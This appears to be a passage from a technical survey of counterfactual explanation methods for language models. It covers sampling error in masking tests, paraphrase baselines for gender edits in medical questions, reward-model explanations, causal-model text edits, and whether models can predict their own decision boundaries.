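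The published algorithm requires a score below the threshold, but many of the published explanations score exactly 5 out of 10. If 5 is allowed, the chances rise to 37 per cent at a rate of 0.6 and 3 per cent at 0.8. The prompt with a rate of 0.6 would then have about seven false explanations, more than the five the algorithm returns. Most of the political headlines scored 8 or more out of 10, which suggests higher rates and fewer errors, but a headline with a true rate of 0.6 also scores that high about 17 per cent of the time, so a selection of high scorers will include some of these.

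At a rate of 0.6, taking 100 responses per version lowers the chance of a false explanation to about 2.7 per cent per word, or roughly one false explanation for every two 20-word prompts. Taking 200 responses lowers it to about one for every 19 prompts, but testing the single words alone then requires 4,200 generations.

A retest takes fewer generations. The algorithm could screen every word with ten responses and generate 100 new ones only for words that score 4 or fewer. About three words with no effect would reach the retest in each prompt, and one such word would pass it in about every 11 prompts. The total would be about 540 generations per prompt. The retest needs new responses because reusing the first ten would carry over their chance results. The screen would also miss some real causes, including about 37 per cent of words whose masking lowers the rate from 0.6 to 0.4.

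*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test of whether a rate is below a threshold, which needs more samples the closer the rate is to the threshold. The researchers wanted to know whether models would comply with harmful requests less than 40 per cent of the time after edits such as misspelling or translation. They calculated that the test needed 79 samples for a model that complied with 22.7 per cent of the unedited requests, 159 for one that complied with 27.7 per cent, and more than 2,000 for models with higher rates.

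With ten responses, this test shows at the usual 5 per cent level that a rate is below one half only if at most one response has the behaviour. A standard correction for repeated testing divides the 5 per cent among the words tested. With ten words, only a score of 0 is then low enough. For a ten-word headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, the algorithm returned two explanations for Llama, both at 3 out of 10, and five for OLMo, three at 0 and two at 1. Only OLMo's three explanations at 0 would pass the corrected test.

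Not every odd explanation is due to chance. In a headline about a Boeing whistleblower, masking any one of the words "from", "is" or "to" lowered OLMo's score from 7 out of 10 to 0. Drops this large are very unlikely to be chance, yet these words have no political content. A more likely cause is the underscore that replaces the word, which makes the headline look damaged and may change what OLMo writes whichever word is masked. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests for such side effects by comparing each targeted edit with a baseline edit, as the next section explains.

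### The choice of score and classifier

Which words count as explanations also depends on how the method combines the scores. Suppose that masking "lonely" in a story prompt gives nine stories with a sentiment score of 0.3 and one with −0.9, while masking "storm" gives six stories at 0.2 and four at −0.1. The averages are 0.18 and 0.08, so both words are explanations if the average has to be above zero. Only "lonely" is an explanation if at most a fifth of the stories may be negative, and only "storm" is if no story may score below −0.5.

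A publisher who cares about general tone may be content with the average. For toxic text, Goethals and colleagues argue that publishers should aim for practically no toxic responses, but their threshold still allows 5 in 100, about eight times OLMo's average rate on the test prompts. Testing a stricter threshold requires far more responses. Under Cheon and colleagues' formula, showing at the 5 per cent significance level that the rate is below 1 per cent requires at least 299 responses, none of them toxic. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires at least 2,995, again with none toxic.

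The classifier's mistakes also affect the explanation. The classifier labelled all ten of Llama's articles about the US central bank keeping interest rates steady as right-leaning, and masking "inflation" in the headline reduced the count to zero. This result would be the same whether Llama wrote partisan articles or the classifier associates financial news with right-leaning outlets. Goethals and colleagues assume that the classifier is good enough. To check, people would have to label some of the articles written before and after the masking, because a masked headline may lead to strange text that the classifier labels less accurately.

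### Comparing new responses with the original

Some users have no particular characteristic in mind and want to know why the model gave one answer and not another. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) therefore scores each new response against the original one. One score measures how strongly the new response contradicts the original, and another measures how much less helpful it is. The method searches for the fewest edits that push the score past a threshold. It blanks out parts of the prompt and has a second model fill them in, much as in MiCE and RELITC, but without training that model for the task. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave an informative answer when the prompt asked about the most important part of its job instead of the worst part.

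A simple version of the search tries every piece, keeps the best replacement and repeats. CELL works within a fixed budget of queries, spreading them over many edits at first and then concentrating on the most promising. On 500 short prompts about moral questions, cut into two-word pieces, CELL found a contradicting response for 71 per cent of prompts with the smaller Llama model, changing about a quarter of the words. The simple search found one for 59 per cent. On long documents, the simple search became impractical, while CELL's number of queries levelled off.

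CELL generates one response per edited prompt and keeps the best result, so random variation can look like the effect of an edit. If the unchanged prompt gives a contradicting answer on 5 per cent of reruns, 50 edits with no effect will produce at least one contradiction 92 per cent of the time. The published results are consistent with this. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.25, the share of CELL's final responses that contradicted the original rose from 75 to 85 per cent, while the share for a baseline that makes one attempt stayed between 12 and 14 per cent. Running the original and the edited prompt several times each would show how many of the contradictions recur.

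*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test of whether editing a prompt changes the model's responses. It also needs no classifier for a particular characteristic. The test takes a batch of responses to the original prompt and another to the edited prompt, and converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the similarities within the original batch with those between the two batches, then repeats the comparison many times with the responses shuffled between batches. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the edit probably had an effect.

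Rauba and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to answer a healthcare question in various roles. None of the eight tests with medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, found a significant change, but five of the eight with other roles, such as comedian or child, did. The test can show that the meaning of the responses shifted, but someone still has to read them to find out how. It was also less sensitive with longer prompts.

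### Explaining the scores that responses receive

Randomness is no longer a problem when the system to be explained scores text instead of writing it. Developers train language models using reward models, which give each response a score meant to reflect how much people would like it. A reward model ranks the higher-scoring of two responses first. This ranking has only two possible outcomes and does not vary from run to run, so it is similar to a classifier's decision to approve or deny a loan.

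*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains such preferences by editing the responses and leaving the prompt unchanged. GPT-4o makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better on one of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness or verbosity. The rewrite is a valid counterfactual if it reverses the preference. Jiang and colleagues found valid counterfactuals for both responses in 69 and 80 per cent of comparisons on two datasets of short responses, but in only 33 per cent on a third dataset, with responses of about 800 words. The other methods they tested did not exceed 26 per cent on any dataset.

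The rewrites also exposed flaws in the reward models. One model correctly preferred a response that avoided helping a user bet on dog fights, but gave it an even higher score after GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful. Two larger reward models also favoured disrespectful rewrites.

A rewrite meant to be less polite may also be shorter or vaguer, so a changed score does not prove that politeness mattered. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks each explanation in both directions. Adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Explanations from Jiang and colleagues' method passed both checks 19 to 23 per cent of the time, and those that GPT-4o wrote directly passed 35 to 38 per cent of the time. Training a model to prefer explanations that had passed raised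 the rate to between 38 and 48 per cent. Some of the failures may be due to poor rewrites rather than wrong explanations.

### Long prompts and agents

The number of generations needed grows quickly when a prompt contains whole documents. Masking each word of a 1,000-word prompt once, with ten responses per version including the original, takes 10,010 generations. Goethals and colleagues suggest working down from chapters to sections, sentences and words. If the prompt has 50 sentences of 20 words, masking each sentence and then each word of the sentence that affects the response takes 710. But this search can fail if the document gives the same fact twice, because masking either sentence leaves the other in place. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses an AI system to choose the edits by looking for unexpected responses and testing possible causes.

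Agents are even harder to explain. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as clicking a button on a web page, and sees the result. An edit at one step changes what the agent sees at the next, so the edited run soon has little in common with the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines web agents that sometimes try to use page elements that do not exist. Removing the valid action an agent had chosen caused this error in only 38 per cent of cases, and the run diverged from the original within one step. Corrupting the list of available actions did not change the agent's choice when the selected element also appeared in the agent's history.

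*ToolAnchor* (2026) tests the effect of changing a single decision in a failed run. It keeps the history up to that step, replaces the agent's reasoning and action there, carries out the new action and lets an agent continue from the result. If the task then succeeds, the new decision may be the reason. But the later steps are also random, so the task might have succeeded without the change. Rerunning from the original decision several times would show how often that happens.

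Users may also wonder whether a different request would have led to a better outcome. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) predict a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a guaranteed high probability. In a test on controlling a wireless network, their method did better than rerunning the agent with the new request, which also changes the agent's random choices. But if the set contains both success and failure, the user still does not know whether the new request would have helped.

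## Whether an edit changes only what it is meant to change

In a table, a researcher can change one cell from "male" to "female" and leave every other cell alone. In text, a patient's gender may show in a pronoun, a first name and the word "wife". Those words also carry other information, such as the age and ethnicity suggested by a first name. Changing the gender means choosing new words, and the model may react to those words rather than to the gender. An edit that changes more than its target factor is confounded, because nobody can tell which change altered the output.

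### One factor, many wordings

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace argue that every edit to a text has this problem. They draw on treatment variation irrelevance, an assumption from epidemiology that every way of giving a treatment leads to the same result. For example, "the effect of the drug" has a single value only if the drug works equally well as a pill and as an injection. Otherwise, the phrase is ambiguous unless we specify how the drug was given.

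Writing "patient gender: female" at the top of a medical file and changing every "he" to "she" are two versions of the same edit. If a model responds differently to them, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Researchers can specify the edit so narrowly that only one version remains, or repeat it in many wordings to see whether the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues used an easier check, testing whether the edit changes the output more than a harmless rewording does.

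They tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those where gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer on 14.9 per cent of the questions, and paraphrasing one random sentence changed it on 14.1 per cent. The difference is about seven questions and could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), so the first figure alone would overstate the model's gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model did react more to gender, changing its answer on 7.4 per cent of the questions after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase (p = 0.04), though the difference is only about 13 questions.

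### Making the comparison fair

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much text as the edit does. A small Llama model changed its answer to one medical question in 6 per cent of cases when paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the tokens, and in 14 per cent of cases when they changed 60 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens that each edit changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share. For a gender swap that changed one token out of 58, the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

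The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model. The flip rate only counts changed answers. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't register the change. Yang and colleagues prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

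P and Q are the probabilities of the answers before and after the edit, M is their average, and the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For the shift from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02.

The test then takes the difference between the two divergences for each case:

Δ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

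Suppose the targeted edit gives divergences of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.06 on three cases, and the paraphrase gives 0.08, 0.03 and 0.04. The differences are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02, which average 0.01, and a paired t-test checks whether this average is reliably above zero. Pairing helps because any edit to a borderline case tends to produce a large divergence, and the subtraction removes much of what the two edits share.

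In simulations, Yang and colleagues added random shifts of known size to the models' real outputs. The divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed, partly because the simulated flips also depended on a random draw of each answer. When there was no effect, the tests gave a false positive about 4 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5.

### Which effects survive

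MedPerturb (2025), a set of 100 patient descriptions, had suggested that language models react more than clinicians do to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated its experiment with two Llama models and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases or added emphatic language, and compared the effect of each edit with that of a paraphrase. They used five measures, which made 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than the paraphrase. All five involved emphatic language and the smaller model. Emphatic language flipped that model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

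These emphatic rewrites were also among the hardest edits to match with a paraphrase of the right size. Of the edits that changed over 20 per cent of the tokens, only about a fifth had a matching paraphrase, and all the other paraphrases changed too little. For gender edits, 98 per cent of the paraphrases matched. Half of the paraphrases for emphatic edits still reached at least 97 per cent of their target, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

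Rerunning the unchanged prompt controls for a model's randomness, but it can't replace the paraphrase baseline. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edited prompt's answers differed from the original's by more than random sampling would explain. In 12 of those 14, no measure showed a larger effect from the edit than from paraphrasing. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for some of the drop from 14 combinations to 2.

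Gender may have an effect even when the result is below the baseline. A test of a hundred cases can miss a small effect, and rewording a patient's account may change its medical meaning, which would make the baseline too high. The method does detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's.

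It also found a small bias in occupational biographies. Two Qwen models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues measured the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". They then fitted

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + error

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. For both models β was about −0.5, so changing a biography to female consistently moved the models towards "nurse". A shift of that size would lower a probability from 50 to 38 per cent. But the models were nearly certain about most biographies, so the larger model's flip rate exceeded the baseline by only 0.7 points.

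The regression works because it accounts for the direction of a change, which the divergence ignores. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a loan, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.0 on average over 70 scenarios. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline when measured by divergence. An edit that always favours one group by one unit can have the same divergence as a paraphrase that moves decisions by one unit in random directions, although only the edit's effect indicates a preference. The null result therefore leaves open whether the model favours some groups.

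The effects of paraphrasing don't always cancel out, either. In a replication of a study on pain treatment, paraphrasing significantly shifted GPT-2's average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. A test for bias should therefore compare the direction of the edit's effect with that of the paraphrase's effect, as the biography test does.

### Typos and masks

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists twelve science questions that models answered correctly until an ordinary typing error was added. When some of the spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" were doubled, a model chose stained glass windows instead of a brick wall. In another question, writing "off" for "of" led a model to say that snow is not a form of precipitation.

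Tran picked these examples, so they don't show how common such flips are. On a test of 1,172 questions, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers. Accuracy fell by less than one point on average, because some wrong answers became right. An edit that changes nothing relevant can therefore flip around 4 per cent of answers, and researchers could mistake these flips for the effect of a factor they care about.

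Masking a word avoids having to choose a new one, but the mask itself may affect the model's answer, as the underscores in headlines probably did with OLMo. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan. When black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Sridhar, Xue and Wong measure such bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer on complete inputs and on randomly masked ones.

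Their correction replaces the model's scores for the possible answers, z, with Wz + b. They fit W and b to make the corrected answers on masked inputs match the model's answers on complete inputs. This reduced the bias on images, tables and medical questions in which a placeholder replaced some of the words. Fitting separate corrections for different shares of masked words worked better. However, the method needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't be applied to the whole articles that Goethals and colleagues generated from masked headlines.

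Deleting or replacing words instead of masking them also has side effects. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in a model's reasoning, masks words that name a social group because deleting them would disturb the syntax and replacing them would introduce another group. It uses one mask for each token it removes so that the remaining words keep their positions, but the masks may still bias the answer.

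### Facts that depend on each other

An edit can also change too little. If a CV gives an applicant's age as 55 and describes thirty years of work, changing only the age to 25 makes the CV impossible, and the contradiction may affect the model's decision. Shortening the career as well makes the CV consistent, but a new decision may then be due to the lost experience. The right edit depends on whether the question is about the stated age alone or about everything that comes with being younger.

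*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one attribute alone as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text. The result doesn't depend on a single CV, but estimating it requires a good model of what the rest of a text can contain. If that model leaves out something relevant, the estimate is biased.

For a time, people were the standard source of coherent edits. For CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, crowd workers rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food, and other workers labelled the results. Researchers could then check whether an explanation correctly predicted how a model's output would differ between the two versions. But the reviews are short and cover only four aspects, and an editor can only guess what the reviewer would have written if the food had been worse.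 Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, also counted 89 failed edits, for which most of the labellers saw no change in the intended aspect.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the editor's guess with an explicit causal model. Its three datasets are interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, forum posts for predicting a disease, and personal statements for rating job applicants. In each, equations with random terms generate facts about a person. GPT-4o then turns these facts into a text of about 300 words, following a randomly chosen template and personal background.

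To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one fact and update the others as in causal recourse. GPT-4o then writes the text again at temperature 0, with the same template and background. In the nurse dataset, for example, the department is

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + ε)

Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is 0 for an African American nurse, and ε is the random term, which stays the same. If ε is 0.8, a male African American nurse gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. Changing the nurse to a woman gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The rewritten interview therefore differs from the original in both gender and department.

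Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test eight explanation methods on five models. One of their scores is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects the model more. Counterfactuals written by a language model scored 0.49 on average, about the same as guessing. The best method, which searches for existing texts that resemble the original and have the new value, scored 0.74.

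On CEBaB, by contrast, language models' edits had done better than such searches. Toker and colleagues suggest the models did well there because they imitate the small edits people make, not because they capture how facts depend on each other. The main comparison may slightly understate the language model's performance. In a side test on the job applicants, the model scored 0.58 when told to keep all other facts fixed, but the main comparison used a prompt that scored 0.54.

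Even with an explicit causal model, changing one fact can also change unrelated wording, because GPT-4o rewrites the whole text. In one published pair, the interviewer greets the male nurse as James but greets the female nurse without a name. Human readers found only 85 per cent of the intended facts in the job applicants' statements, so some rewrites may lack the intended change.

This makes another result harder to interpret. GPT-4o reacted less to job applicants' race, gender and age than the three models trained on the data did. Toker and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. But GPT-4o reacted more to nurses' race than any of the other four models did. Without a paraphrase baseline, we can't tell how much of either reaction is due to race.

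The equations are also invented, which is acceptable for testing explanation methods because they only have to describe how the model reacts. Nobody knows the true equations for a real applicant, and causal recourse has the same problem.

### Cancelling side effects and checking edits

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to cancel the side effects of rewriting by rewriting twice. They study reward models. Suppose a reward model takes off 2 points for negative sentiment and 1 point for typos, and gives a positive review with typos 5 points. A language model that makes the review negative will probably fix the typos too, so the score becomes 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and sentiment seems to be worth only 1 point. Rewriting the new version back to positive leaves the typos fixed and gives 6. The two rewrites differ by 2 points, which is the true effect of sentiment.

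Rewriting each text twice cancels the rewriter's side effects if they are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the sentiment. For some edits, the side effects differ by direction. Klein asked a language model to add or remove negation in product reviews without changing their meaning. Removing negation can sharpen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", while adding it often weakened the opinion, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". Rewriting twice would not cancel such changes. The method also estimates an average over many texts, so it can't explain a single decision.

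Klein instead filters the edits. The study tests whether the scores of probes, which are formulas that read a concept such as occupation from a model's internal state, also depend on other attributes, such as gender. Two language models judge each pair of original and edited texts without being told which is which or what should have changed. Klein keeps an edit only if both models' answers indicate that it changes the intended attribute, preserves the concept being measured and has no major side effect. For the product reviews, Klein uses a word list to check the intended change instead.

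| Text | Intended change | Edits that both judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Gender | 93% |
| Product reviews | First-person wording | 68% |
| Product reviews | Negation | 58% |
| Restaurant reviews from CEBaB | Opinion of the food | 41% |
| Online comments | Religious or sexual identity | 13% and 29% in two sets of swaps |

The identity swaps mostly failed because the group was part of a claim. If a comment reports that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight also changes the accusation.

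Each judge is unreliable on its own, and their agreement ranged from barely above chance to moderate. Klein tested them by planting errors in edits they had accepted. Both judges missed a reversed opinion in at most 8 per cent of cases and contradictory gender cues in 18 per cent, but they accepted most changes to minor facts. On CEBaB, which has human labels, 94 per cent of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83 per cent before filtering. The filter also discarded half of the correct edits, so the remaining texts may be unrepresentative.

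Other studies add different checks. For *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer read 100 edits that a judge model had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the intended feature. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model can mark a gender edit as infeasible, and automatic checks reject rewrites whose length changes too much. The paper's edits to maths problems are exact because each one only replaces or removes a separate sentence stating an opinion. Researchers can make such exact edits when they have inserted the factor themselves, but a real loan application rarely states each fact in its own sentence.

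Even a perfect edit needs a comparison, because the model may react to any new words. Klein's placebo edits replace neutral words with synonyms. Across equally accurate probes trained on data in which gender and occupation were correlated, gender edits moved the score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between surgeons and nurses, while placebo edits typically moved it by 1 to 6 per cent. For CEBaB, however, the placebos changed less text than the human rewrites did, so a difference in their effects could come from the amount of text changed. Matching the length of paraphrases is meant to prevent this problem.

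### When sensitivity is itself the finding

One reply to Yang and colleagues is that sensitivity to wording is a fact about a model, just as gender bias would be. If swapping the gender in a patient's file changes the diagnosis on every run, the swapped file is a valid counterfactual, whatever caused the change. The hospital has learnt that the diagnosis depends on a detail that should not matter, and so has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

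This shows whether the decision is stable, but not whether gender was the reason, since rewording the file without changing the gender might also have changed the diagnosis. It doesn't show that women get worse care, because the flips may go both ways. The hospital also can't tell from it what to fix. If any rewording can change the diagnosis, removing gender from the files won't help. A later section covers the same problem in tests that compare a model's stated reasons with the results of edits.

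The paraphrase baseline averages over patients, so gender could have decided a few of the diagnoses even with flip rates of 14.9 and 14.1 per cent. To test this for one patient, a researcher could write the file in 20 wordings, make a male and a female version of each, and run all 40 through the model. If every male version gets one diagnosis and every female version gets another, incidental wording is an unlikely cause. If the diagnoses vary as much among the male versions as between the male and female ones, telling the patient that gender was the reason would be misleading, even though the original swap did change the answer.

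## Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A credit model only returns scores, so people who want a counterfactual have to search for one by testing altered inputs. A language model can also write one. The user asks it to change the input so that it would have answered differently, and the altered input is called a self-generated counterfactual. This takes one extra request instead of dozens or hundreds of queries. But the result is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour, and it may be wrong. If a separate rule system made the decision, as in a case discussed later, the model is describing a system other than itself.

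*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduced a way to check such predictions. In its example, the user gives Llama 2 a CV, and the model answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The user then asks for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. Given the edited CV in a new session, the model answers yes, so the counterfactual is valid. Another no would have shown that the model's prediction was wrong.

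Madsen and colleagues asked five models, on four datasets, what would have changed their answers. Llama 2 and Mistral consistently produced valid counterfactuals only for film reviews, and Falcon did poorly throughout. They also noted that a model can produce valid counterfactuals without knowing anything about itself, if it both labels and edits reviews as people do. Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness in edits by a separate model when they tested with swapped labels.

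### Why the check needs a fresh context

A language model's input includes the whole conversation so far. If the model rereads the CV in the same conversation, its input also includes its earlier answer and the request to reverse it, and it may say yes just because the user asked for a yes.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six datasets, with and without the conversation in view. On school maths problems, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters never gave the target answer in a fresh context, but gave it 86 per cent of the time with the conversation in view. On sentences from film reviews, the conversation had the opposite effect on one DeepSeek model, lowering its success rate from 92 to 54 per cent.

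In one maths problem, a box holds 2 pounds of sweets. Someone triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the total, which gives 16. Llama 3.1 had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh context. For a starting weight w, the final weight is 2(3w + 2), so only 3.5 pounds gives 25.

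Under the simplest prompt, no model succeeded on more than 13 per cent of the maths problems in a fresh context. The models had to answer without writing out any working, and the edit had to produce one exact number, so the low rates may reflect poor mental arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge. On the film sentences, six of the seven models reached the target label at least 84 per cent of the time.

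### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

A valid counterfactual may still change the input much more than necessary. With free text, nobody can run the model on every possible input to find the smallest edit that works. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using three small tables that contain every combination of a few features.

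One table lists 1,600 houses, covering every combination of 20 floor areas, 1 to 5 bedrooms, 1 to 4 bathrooms and 1 to 4 floors. Each model predicted whether each house cost more than $1.5 million. These answers show the model's entire decision boundary, so the researchers could take any house and look up the most similar one that got the other answer. The other two tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from their age and education, and whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The predictions don't need to be accurate, because a counterfactual only has to describe how the model would have answered.

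Mayne and colleagues measured changes with the Gower distance:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The formula divides the change in each of the p features by that feature's full range, then averages the results. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes on every feature. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is how much farther it is from the original than the nearest valid counterfactual is.

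Suppose a model values a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors below $1.5 million, and the nearest valid counterfactual is the same house with 4,000 square feet. Areas range from 500 to 10,000, so the distance is (2,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is about 0.67 and the excess distance about 0.62. This counterfactual is valid, but the owner learns only that the model values a very large house more highly than an ordinary one, and can't tell how much more space would be enough or whether space matters more than bathrooms.

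Now suppose the model proposes 2,500 square feet. This counterfactual is invalid, though it looks much more useful, because the model still values that house below $1.5 million. An owner who trusted it would wrongly expect a 500-square-foot extension to change the valuation.

Mayne and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and four open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. After each prediction, they asked the model for either any counterfactual or the smallest change that would alter the prediction, with the distance formula explained in the prompt. The table shows averages over the seven models.

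| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance if valid | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

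Across all three tasks, the models found a minimal counterfactual 2.9 per cent of the time by default and 14.9 per cent of the time when asked for one. No model exceeded 32 per cent on any task. By default, models often chose extreme values. When o3 had to change a house's price to above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46 per cent of the time. All its default counterfactuals were valid, but on the heart disease task they overshot by half the maximum distance on average.

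When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to change their answers. The low excess distances for these requests make the models look better than they are, because the distances are calculated only for valid counterfactuals. A very small edit is valid only if the original was already close to the decision boundary. The conflict between making a valid change and making a minimal one persisted at a higher temperature. In tests on Llama 3.3, it also persisted with three other distance formulas and 20 rewordings of each request.

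### What limits the models

Mayne and colleagues considered three possible causes. One was that the decision boundary moves between runs, which would leave the model no fixed target. They gave Llama 3.3 the income task in 50 wordings, and its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. 91.4 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 wordings.

The models might also have failed because they couldn't work with the distance formula. To test this, Mayne and colleagues asked them which of four houses was closest to a given one. Models trained to reason at length were right at least 98 per cent of the time, and the others 58 to 72 per cent. Poor arithmetic may therefore hold back some models, but it can't explain the failures of o3, which got every question right.

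The remaining possibility is that models don't predict their own answers well. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought from a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. Instead, the model reasoned about house prices in general, for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. They then gave it a six-step plan that included proposing at least five candidates, predicting its own answer to each, and choosing the closest one that would work. The model followed the plan, but the share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and many of its self-predictions appeared to be wrong. The researchers suggest this is unsurprising because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in another conversation.

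A model that can run itself doesn't have to predict its answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual case, and instead lets them send that case to a fresh copy of themselves. In the house example, a program could test the 16 larger areas by repeatedly halving the range. If more space never lowers the valuation, it would find the smallest sufficient area in at most five runs. *iFlip* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, revising a counterfactual over several rounds using feedback such as the model's confidence. It balanced validity and minimality better than three earlier methods. But these searches, like those in earlier sections, don't rely on the model's knowledge of itself.

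### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. When asked for the smallest change on the income task, the small Gemma 2 model and o3 produced valid counterfactuals about half the time. Yet *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, calls scale the strongest determinant of quality.

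Kalyvas and colleagues tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one statement follows from another (inference), then wrote minimal edits to change their own labels. The correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The table shows flip rates for Qwen under a direct prompt for the edit and under a prompt to list the words that caused the label and then change only those.

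| Parameters | Reviews: direct | Reviews: words first | Inference: direct | Inference: words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% | 12% | 53% | 55% |
| 3 billion | 22% | 29% | 55% | 72% |
| 7 billion | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| 14 billion | 81% | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| 72 billion | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

When the model listed the words first, its edits were the closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and in 15 they best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence. The effect on faithfulness was mixed. The explanations were more faithful than those from the direct prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, but less faithful for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on marked words rose from 54 to 60 per cent, while the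 flip rate fell from 94 to 83 per cent. These results only partly support Kalyvas and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt lowers faithfulness. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found mixed effects from a similar prompt.

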